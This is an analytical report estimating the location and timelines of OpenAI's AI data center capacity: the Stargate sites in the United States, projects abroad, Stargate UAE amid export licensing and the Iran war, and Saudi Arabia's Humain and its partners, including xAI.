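The last 206 MW is an extrapolation. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about the way Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI estimated that it would start operating seven months later. Epoch AI based that interval on Building 3 starting in April, but its timeline now puts that start in late May, which would move Building 8's start to the second half of November. All eight buildings may well be running in early December, but 618 MW is the safer figure for anyone who needs confirmation from the companies.

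OpenAI had planned to expand the campus from 1.2 GW of facility power to 2.1 GW, but in early 2026 it dropped the expansion and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW site. The change matters for a count by tenant but barely affects a count by host country, because the same amount of power will probably go to AI chips in the same Texas town.

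### The other American sites

OpenAI announced five more Stargate sites in the United States in September 2025 and a sixth, in Michigan, at the end of October. In the summer of 2026 it added two very large projects in Ohio and Georgia. None of these eight sites is known to have chips running.

| Site | Builder | Chip owner | Planned power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 MW IT (2.0 GW facility) | August 2027 to November 2028 |
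| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 1,750 MW IT (about 2.2 GW facility) | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 857 MW IT (1.2 GW facility) | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW facility | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW facility | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW facility | Unknown |
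| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not announced | About 8 GW IT | 2028 to 2032 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | Not announced | 3.2 GW from the utility | 2028 to 2032 |

The first six sites and Abilene total a little over 9 GW of facility power, including 1.2 GW at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that the seven together would have the computing capacity of 20 million H100s, about as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This estimate depends on chips that were not yet in wide use. For Shackelford, it assumes Nvidia's next generation and works out to about 2,600 H100 equivalents per megawatt, twice the figure for Abilene.

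Comparisons of the sites often mix facility power with IT power. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*, for example, lists Abilene at about 1.2 GW, which is facility power, and Shackelford at 1.4 GW, which is IT power. Measured the same way, Shackelford will have about 70% more power than Abilene.

The **Shackelford County** campus is 20 km from the Abilene campus. Vantage has promised to hand over the first of ten buildings in late 2026, but a state filing lists February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment, and so estimates that the first 140 MW will be ready in August 2027. In the latest satellite image, from April 2026, three buildings had steel frames and one was getting its roof.

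**Doña Ana County** will have the most IT power of the original seven campuses. By June 2026, builders had prepared the ground and started on the main structures, but no building had a complete roof. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects completion at the end of 2028, a year later than the date in a stormwater permit, because the work had not advanced far enough to meet that date. The campus is to generate its own electricity with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

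**Milam County** may be the next to open. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is building and will operate the site, and OpenAI and SoftBank have each invested $500 million in the company. According to regulatory filings, construction of the first building was due to finish by October 2026, after which the chips would still have to be installed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives no date for individual buildings. Similar campuses have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to grow from cleared land to 1 GW. At that pace, Milam would reach 1 GW in early 2028, but Epoch AI estimates the end of that year because delays are more common than early finishes.

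The three northern sites were further behind in the spring of 2026. Images showed foundation work in Port Washington and Saline Township. Some land had been cleared at Lordstown, but that site is mainly a factory for servers and other data center equipment. The town has banned future data centers. Opponents are fighting the Saline Township project in Michigan, which Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025) originally described as a campus of more than 1 GW.

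The planned Pike County campus would have approximately 8 GW of IT power (OpenAI, 2026), about half of what Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites had in late 2026. The headline figure of 10 GW refers to new energy infrastructure for the site. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, and SB Energy will own and operate the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Only the first 800 MW has a date, 2028.

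Although OpenAI has signed a lease in Pike County, the financing suggests that not everyone is sure it can pay for 20 years. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears, including up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value.

In Effingham County, OpenAI is designing and developing the data center itself, which would give it direct control of a site instead of rented space in someone else's. *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, which the utility will deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032.

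Political opposition could delay several of these projects. In the November 3, 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and grid connections, publish construction plans in advance and stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Epoch AI estimated the projects' completion dates before the elections.

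### Projects abroad

OpenAI announced its first foreign Stargate project in May 2025, four months after the American program. The name has since become what Bloomberg calls a catchall brand for the company's data center plans. The projects abroad range from a campus under construction to letters of intent.

| Country | Announced | Announced power | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 1 GW | Under construction, with the first 200 MW due around December |
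| Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW, with a possible 290 MW more | Dropped by OpenAI |
| Britain | September 2025 | None given (8,000 Nvidia chips at first, possibly 31,000) | Paused as of April because of energy costs |
| South Korea | October 2025 | About 20 MW at first | Announced, later progress unclear |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Up to 500 MW | Announced, later progress unclear |
| India | February 2026 | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | Announced, later progress unclear |

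OpenAI's October 2025 agreements in South Korea were mainly about memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the memory that AI chips need, agreed to expand production for Stargate. SK Telecom and several Samsung companies also agreed to explore building data centers in the country. The planned initial capacity is about 20 MW, a fifth of that of a single building in Abilene, so South Korea matters far more to OpenAI as a supplier of memory chips than as a location for data centers.

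The project planned in Argentina is much larger. OpenAI and Sur Energy, a local energy company, signed a letter of intent for a data center of up to 500 MW in Patagonia, costing up to $25 billion. A letter of intent does not oblige either side to build. OpenAI was to buy computing capacity from the data center, and Sur Energy was to find the partners and most of the money.

In India, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 MW. The partners may expand this to 1 GW, the figure reported in headlines.

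OpenAI's other foreign ventures have no known computing site. For example, Converge Digest mentions SB OAI Japan, a joint venture with SoftBank, but that company was set up to sell AI services to Japanese businesses.

OpenAI signed contracts for 3 GW in the United States during roughly the same months that it withdrew from Norway and Britain, so the withdrawals were not a general retreat from building. It appears to have preferred sites where it could get a lot of power soon and at an acceptable price, and more of those were in the United States.

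### OpenAI's capacity by country

A rough division by country has to start from individual sites, so the table counts the running sites named above, in megawatts of IT power, and assigns each one entirely to OpenAI. This overstates OpenAI's share in Atlanta, where Microsoft is probably also a user. Any of the speculative matches could also be wrong.

| Site | Epoch AI's label for OpenAI | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
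|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Stated without a qualifier | 0 | 206 | 824 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Likely | 0 | 321 | 636 |
| Project Osmium, Iowa | Speculative | 95 | 190 | 190 |
| Goodyear, Arizona (H100s only) | Likely | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| CoreWeave Chester, Virginia | Speculative | 27 | 27 | 82 |
| CoreWeave Marble, North Carolina | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| CoreWeave Dalton, Georgia | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 28 |
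| **United States** | | **122** | **829** | **1,910** |
| CoreWeave Norway | Speculative | 0 | 42 | 42 |

Epoch AI also lists about 58,000 newer B200 chips at Goodyear, which would add roughly 120 MW when running. Other tracked sites may also serve OpenAI.

At the end of 2025, the known American sites made up 829 MW (44%) of OpenAI's 1,900 MW, and the Norwegian site made up 2%. The location of the remaining 1,029 MW is unknown.

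If the remaining 1,029 MW is distributed like other AI capacity outside China, 80% of it, or 823 MW, is in the United States. That would bring the American total to 1,652 MW, or 87%. The 80% is based on Epoch AI's trade estimate that the United States has 72% of the world total and China about 10%, which makes the American share outside China 72 ÷ 90.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
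|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total (MW) | 600 | 1,900 | 5,000–6,000 (forecast) |
| Known American sites | 20% | 44% | 32–38% |
| Known foreign sites | 0% | 2% | About 1% |
| Location unknown | 80% | 54% | 61–67% |
| United States, with 80% of the unknown part | 84% | 87% | 86–87% |

The United States therefore hosted an estimated 84 to 87% or so of OpenAI's running capacity at all three dates. The share looks stable largely because of the 80% assumption, and the data are not enough to identify a trend. The true share could well be higher, because most of the suppliers' largest AI sites are American. If OpenAI's totals are facility power, the known sites also account for 20 to 50% more of those totals than the table shows.

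The 2026 total is the least well-supported number in this calculation. The known sites grew by about 1.1 GW during the year, which would bring OpenAI from 1.9 GW to about 3 GW, or to 3.4 GW if the disclosed totals are facility power. Reaching 5 GW would require at least another 1.6 GW that nobody has publicly matched to OpenAI. The new contracts with Amazon and others make that possible, but 1.6 GW is a lot of capacity to have gone unidentified.

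Announced capacity is split differently between the United States and other countries. At the start of 2026, OpenAI had contracts for about 7 GW in the United States. This estimate subtracts the 3 GW signed in the 90 days before the April announcement from the 10 GW total given then. OpenAI had also announced about 1.75 GW in the United Arab Emirates, Argentina, Norway and South Korea, or 20% of the combined total. By December 2026, the Pike County and Effingham County campuses had raised the US total to about 21 GW, if neither was included in the April figure. Announced capacity abroad was then about 2.5 GW, or 11% of the combined total, excluding Norway and counting the full 1 GW in India.

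The foreign share of announced capacity falls to 5% if it includes only the Emirati campus and the first 100 MW in India. Operating capacity abroad may still grow soon. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be nearly five times the size of the Norwegian site and about 3 to 4% of OpenAI's forecast total.

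## The United Arab Emirates: Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE near Abu Dhabi as the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus. G42 promised the first 200 MW for 2026, but as of early December neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that any chips are running. At first, US export licenses were the main obstacle. Since Iranian attacks damaged data centers in the UAE in March 2026, the Emirati authorities have also had to consider whether to put so much computing capacity in one place.

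### The plan of May 2025

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) and use nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build it and run it with American companies. The announcement emphasized fast service to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km of the UAE, so the planners probably intended the campus more for inference than for training.

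Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

A week after the unveiling, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus. It was the first deal under the new technology agreement between the US and UAE governments, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion.

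OpenAI has announced only the 1 GW cluster on the 5 GW campus, and no tenant for the other 4 GW appears to be public. A count by tenant should therefore give OpenAI 1 GW of planned capacity in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes the entire campus as primarily for OpenAI.

### Who owns, operates and uses the site

| Role at Stargate UAE | Company | Home country |
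|---|---|---|
| Builder | G42 | United Arab Emirates |
| Chip owner | G42 (likely) | United Arab Emirates |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Main user | OpenAI | United States |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | United States |

EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports G42's description of how work is divided between the builder and the operators. Who owns the chips is less certain. Epoch AI labels G42 the likely owner, but interprets the reported export agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or both to buy chips for the site. If Oracle owns them, the arrangement would resemble the one in Abilene.

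Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. At most sites abroad, a chip owner might resist if the host government wanted to restrict a foreign tenant, but OpenAI could not count on G42 to do so.

The May 2025 plan limits use of the campus's computing capacity to US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the two governments agreed to work together to check customers. Emirati organizations would presumably get access as customers of the American operators. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models.

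In November 2025, G42 listed computing infrastructure in France, California, Minnesota, Texas and New York as well as Abu Dhabi. A count by chip owner would assign the UAE any chips that G42 owns at the foreign sites.

### The bargain with the United States

The UAE's two main promises in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology were to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

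The Emirati government must match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with equal investment in the United States, a commitment it reaffirmed in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If it keeps to the agreement, the deal would do little to shift the balance of computing capacity between the two countries. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but that sum covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI.

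In exchange, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. G42 would get 20% of them, or up to 100,000 a year. These numbers come from press reports, not a published agreement.

Abilene has about 50,000 Blackwell chips per 103 MW. At that ratio, the full quota of 500,000 chips a year would fill about 1 GW of capacity annually, and G42's 100,000 would fill just over 200 MW, the size of Stargate UAE's first stage. Each year's 500,000 chips would provide the computing power of about 1.27 million H100s, some 25 times the country's basic three-year cap under the abandoned AI diffusion rule.

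G42's past ties to China made the deal controversial. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) describes an October 2025 Financial Times report about a US intelligence assessment from 2022. According to the assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later helped improve Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered adding G42 to the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions.

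Domino Theory reports that in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the administration for giving G42 easier access to chips despite reported concerns about diversion to China. Warren also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

### Export licenses

The May 2025 agreement did not itself authorize any shipments. American permission came in three steps over the following fourteen months.

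| Date | Recipients | Permission | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Buyers other than G42 | Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars | Not public in detail |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 10, 2026 | Emirati government agencies | Advanced AI chips without a license | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
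| July 10, 2026 | G42 and Core42 | Advanced AI chips without a license | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| July 10, 2026 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Advanced AI chips without a license | Includes their subsidiaries, with no expiry date |

The October licenses followed months of negotiation and pressure from Nvidia, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. They did not cover chips for G42, the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, so G42 still had no permission to buy any for the site.

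G42 received its first approval under the agreement in November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limited G42 and the Saudi company Humain to 35,000 GB300s each. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, also reported 35,000 Blackwell chips each. At Abilene's ratio, G42's chips would need about 72 MW, roughly a third of the first 200 MW. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two Blackwell processors, and 35,000 of those would need about 144 MW. Under either reading, the allowance was too small for the first stage, so G42 or its partners needed further permission to fill the first two buildings.

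American cooperation with the UAE continued despite the war. Officials from both countries met in a working group on March 26, 2026. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance". It also acknowledged G42's progress on its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system for its data centers. The Next Web reports that in February G42 had built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers.

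The first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, according to Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). It is unclear how many arrived or which site they went to. Other data centers in the country were also waiting for American chips, so these may not have gone to Stargate UAE.

### License-free access from July 2026

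On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4, whose members generally need a license for advanced AI chips, and into A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for the most advanced chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted shipments whose final recipient and end users are all on an approved list. G42, Oracle and OpenAI are on the list, so they can supply Stargate UAE without a license. Anthropic is not on the list, but companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce must decide on each application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national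 security adviser.

The exemption does not open the campus to Chinese companies. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the usual license requirement for those companies still applies. Exporters also need a license if they know someone will use the chips to train a model on behalf of a Chinese company for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

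G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list for only 270 days. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless they become US companies by then. If they remain Emirati, they can apply to renew it.

G42 seems to be taking the deadline seriously. In September 2026, The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If such a sale went through, Stargate UAE, whose operators and main user are already American, would also have an American chip owner. Counting capacity by owner would then place the whole site under the United States instead of the UAE, although every chip would still be in Abu Dhabi.

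If G42 lost its approval instead, the chips already in place would presumably stay there, because the rule covers shipments and transfers. Oracle might buy the chips for later buildings, since its own approval has no expiry date. The April deadline therefore threatens G42's role as chip owner more than the site itself.

### Construction to December 2026

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings around June 9, 2025. In October, G42 was still working on the foundations. A satellite image from November 16, 2025 showed both buildings partly complete and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch AI has no later high-resolution image, so its account of 2026 is mostly a projection.

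Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings would open on December 1, 2026, based on a comparison with the data center in Ajman, which was due to open the same month after a delay of more than a year. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI judged that the two sites would open at about the same time.

The companies' statements are consistent with that estimate but less specific. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. EconoTimes noted in late October that G42 still expected the first 200 MW in 2026 but had not given a date. Middle East AI News gives the first stage as 250 MW and mentions unconfirmed figures of 300 and 500 MW from officials, but G42 and Epoch AI both use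 200 MW.

Chip supply does not rule out a December opening. The first building in Abilene was running about three months after Oracle began delivering racks, and G42 and its partners had nearly five months between the license-free rule and the start of December. But the projected date is not evidence that the site has opened, so the best estimate of its running capacity in early December 2026 is still zero.

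The date for the full 1 GW is much less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, construction of eight more 100 MW buildings starts together in December 2025 and takes 18 months, as it did for the first two, so the site reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI considered a staggered start more realistic and chose January 2028 as its median estimate. It expects the site to have about 2.02 million H100e by then, which is eight times the first stage's computing capacity with five times its power, presumably because the later buildings would have newer chips.

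This reasoning does not account for the war, which began three months after the satellite image. If the builders had not started the other eight buildings by December 2026, the same 18-month pace would put completion in mid-2028 at the earliest, so January 2028 looks somewhat optimistic.

### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon's website still listed disruptions to its cloud services in the region. The damaged data centers provided ordinary cloud services, and it is not known whether they held many AI chips.

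The damage showed that American ownership does not protect a data center from a war in the host country, and may even attract an attack. A developer that depended on such a site would have had to move its work elsewhere for at least six months.

In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had already targeted it during the war. Reuters mentions no damage to Stargate UAE.

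Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first attacks. On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the design of the 5 GW campus. Four of Reuters' six anonymous sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives whom the planners had briefed.

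The sources described several kinds of protection:

- The planners are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.
- The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles, as well as electronic jamming equipment.
- Builders would probably use blast-resistant concrete and install extra backup power and cooling.

The 1 GW of Stargate UAE would mostly stay where it is. Two of the sources expected work on this first phase to continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The other 4 GW would probably go to several locations.

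G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Neither statement contradicts Reuters' report, because its sources also expected the first phase to go ahead, and a continuous review could include splitting up the rest. The dispersal claim depends only on Reuters' anonymous sources. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) repeats it without independent confirmation. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

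Spreading out the data centers would reduce the damage from any single strike, but all of them would still be within range of Iran. The mountains are in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Several sites also need more power connections and air defenses than a single campus. Spreading out would be less of a problem for inference, which operators can divide among sites fairly easily, than for training a model on one very large cluster.

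Dispersing the capacity across several sites would leave the UAE's planned total at 5 GW, but the country would no longer have one of the largest single AI sites planned anywhere. Its largest known site would be Stargate UAE at 1 GW, smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which already had 1,246 MW in late November 2026.

### Share of OpenAI's capacity

If OpenAI uses all of Stargate UAE, its share of the company's computing capacity depends mainly on how fast OpenAI grows elsewhere.

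| Running at Stargate UAE | Date | OpenAI's total | Share in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | December 2026, if open | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) | 3–4% |
| 200 MW | December 2026, if open | About 3.2 GW (2025 total plus growth at known sites) | 6% |
| 1 GW | Early 2028 | 10–15 GW (OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027) | 7–10% |

The 10–15 GW range is one reading of OpenAI's phrase "low double-digit" gigawatts. If OpenAI's totals are facility power, all the shares in the table rise by 20 to 50%. The shares fall if Oracle or Emirati customers use part of the site for work unrelated to OpenAI's.

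The UAE would hold a much higher share of OpenAI's capacity only if the company's American projects stalled. If OpenAI reached 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, including the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, and then added only the remaining 800 MW there, the UAE would hold 15 to 17% of the company's total. That is unlikely while so many American sites are under construction.

Comparing computing capacity gives a similar result to comparing power. Stargate UAE's 2.02 million H100e would be about 9% of the combined total if added to the 20 million expected at the seven original American Stargate sites. Epoch AI expects the Doña Ana County campus in New Mexico alone to have 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, two and a half times as much as the whole Emirati cluster.

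Losing the first 200 MW to an attack or a licensing dispute would set OpenAI back, but it could probably move the work to the United States. Losing a full gigawatt in 2028 would be harder to make up for, because that is more than all eight buildings at Abilene provide today.

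## Saudi Arabia: Humain and its foreign tenants

The state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2034, compared with the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Very little of it is running so far, probably tens of megawatts, though nobody appears to have published a reliable figure. xAI (now SpaceXAI) is the only frontier developer to have announced a large site in the country, and there is no public sign that construction has started.

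### What Humain is and what it plans

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025 and now owns 51% of it. The oil company Saudi Aramco acquired the other 49% on November 1, 2026, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Humain builds data centers, rents out chips and develops its own models, including the Arabic language model ALLaM.

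In September 2026, Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Two months later, its 2030 target was 3 GW. Some of the increase may come from counting facility power instead of IT power, because 1.9 GW of IT power would need up to about 2.9 GW of facility power.

Humain told Bloomberg in early September that its plans were on schedule despite the war with Iran. This claim is hard to check against a target eight years away, but the company's first deadlines have passed. By August 2025 it had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam and expected to open up to 100 MW at each site in the second quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025)). Both were still under construction in March 2026, and neither appears to have had a public opening since.

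In October, Humain was looking for a contractor to build a 100 MW data center at Al-Saad in Riyadh for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). This may be a different site from the one Humain started in 2025. If not, the Riyadh project is running years late.

The largest project is at an even earlier stage. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain chose a contractor in September on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which usually means the builder helps with planning before the parties agree on a final price.

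Humain also aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which Fortune (2025) notes would make it the third-largest provider after the United States and China. Its goal of 6 GW would not be enough to reach that share. Europe 2031 forecasts around 370 GW of world capacity in 2031, and 6 GW would be less than 2% of that. Reaching 6% would take over 20 GW, even if world capacity stopped growing in 2031.

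### The agreements

| Partner | First announced | Announced scale | Intended user | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years | Humain and its customers | Amount not public |
| AMD, later with Cisco | May 2025 | 500 MW, later up to 1 GW by 2030 | Humain's cloud customers | Some chips, amount not public |
| Qualcomm | May 2025 | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | Companies and government bodies | 1,024 chips in installation in March 2026 |
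| xAI | November 2025 | 500 MW | xAI | Nothing |
| Amazon | May 2025 | About $5 billion, later up to 150,000 chips | Amazon's cloud customers | Nothing |
| Together AI | August 2026 | 250 MW | Together AI's cloud customers | Nothing |
| Unnamed US customer | October 2026 | 50 MW | The customer | Nothing |
| Nebius | By November 2026 | Up to 50 MW | Nebius's cloud customers | Nothing |

Adding up the rows could overstate the total. In August 2026 alone, Humain announced a 250 MW data center with Together AI and a phase of up to 250 MW with AMD and Cisco. It also expanded a construction contract with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) from 50 MW to 250 MW. The three announcements could refer to three data centers or to one, since Together AI would be a tenant, AMD a chip supplier and Al Moammar a builder. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project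 to 250MW With MIS Deal* reports that work on the additional 200 MW had not begun.

Nvidia's first agreement with Humain was to start with 18,000 GB300 chips, which would need about 37 MW at Abilene's ratio of power to chips. In November 2025, Humain raised the plan to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years (HUMAIN, 2025). That number includes chips for data centers in the United States, and Humain did not say how many would go to each country, but headlines about the Saudi build-out often use it.

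The newest plan is far smaller and more specific. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes about 27,000 chips in two phases. The first is 14 MW of Blackwell chips, to be installed starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. The second is 70 MW of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. The unnamed American customer would get 50 MW in June 2027, and Humain's own cloud service would get the other 20 MW that summer. The second phase still depends on final agreements, and Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets.

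**AMD** makes the only large AI chips that Humain has publicly confirmed are in use. On August 31, 2026, the companies announced that a cluster of MI355X chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia for training and inference. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* does not give the cluster's chip count or power capacity. The next phase, of up to 250 MW, should start operating in the second half of 2027.

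**Qualcomm's** 200 MW is for inference in Saudi Arabia and globally, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised the company. By March 2026, Humain had started installing 1,024 of Qualcomm's older AI100 chips, with the American software company Adobe as the first customer (MEA Tech Watch, *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion*, 2026). Even at a generous 1 kW per chip, these would use only about 1 MW.

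**Amazon** seems to have scaled down its plan or divided it into stages. In May 2025 it and Humain announced an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, which MEA Tech Watch values at $5 billion. In November, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) put the plan at up to 150,000 chips, a mix of Nvidia's and Amazon's own Trainium. By September 2026 Amazon was promising up to 50 MW by 2028, according to a Bloomberg report in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Divided among 150,000 chips, that is about 330 watts each. A Blackwell chip at Abilene needs about 2,060 watts, including its share of the server and network, so 50 MW would be enough for about 24,000 Blackwells.

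Amazon's $5.3 billion Saudi cloud region, due to open in December 2026, is a separate project for general cloud services (ServerNews, *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб*, 2026).

**Together AI**, a San Francisco company, runs and trains mostly open-source models for other businesses. It expects the Saudi partnership to bring in more than $5 billion of annualized revenue in its first year and to serve customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Neither company appears to have given an opening date for the data center.

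**Nebius**, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, would use part of a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Nebius's share would open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027.

### The xAI data center

On November 19, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI and Humain would develop a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia using chips from Nvidia (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025)). He made the announcement with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington. The data center would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States.

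Humain and xAI had signed a framework agreement, which normally leaves binding terms for later contracts. The agreement covered the 500 MW site, a national network of smaller data centers, and the use of xAI's Grok models across the country, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Humain was also to build Grok into its software for government agencies and companies. At least some of the Saudi capacity would therefore presumably run Grok for Saudi users, but the companies did not say how they would divide the site between inference and training.

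Doubts about Saudi access to American chips had delayed the agreement, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk's xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. The US government approved Humain's first chips on the day of Musk's announcement, but the license covered only 35,000. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, a 500 MW data centre would hold about 243,000 Blackwell chips, about seven times as many.

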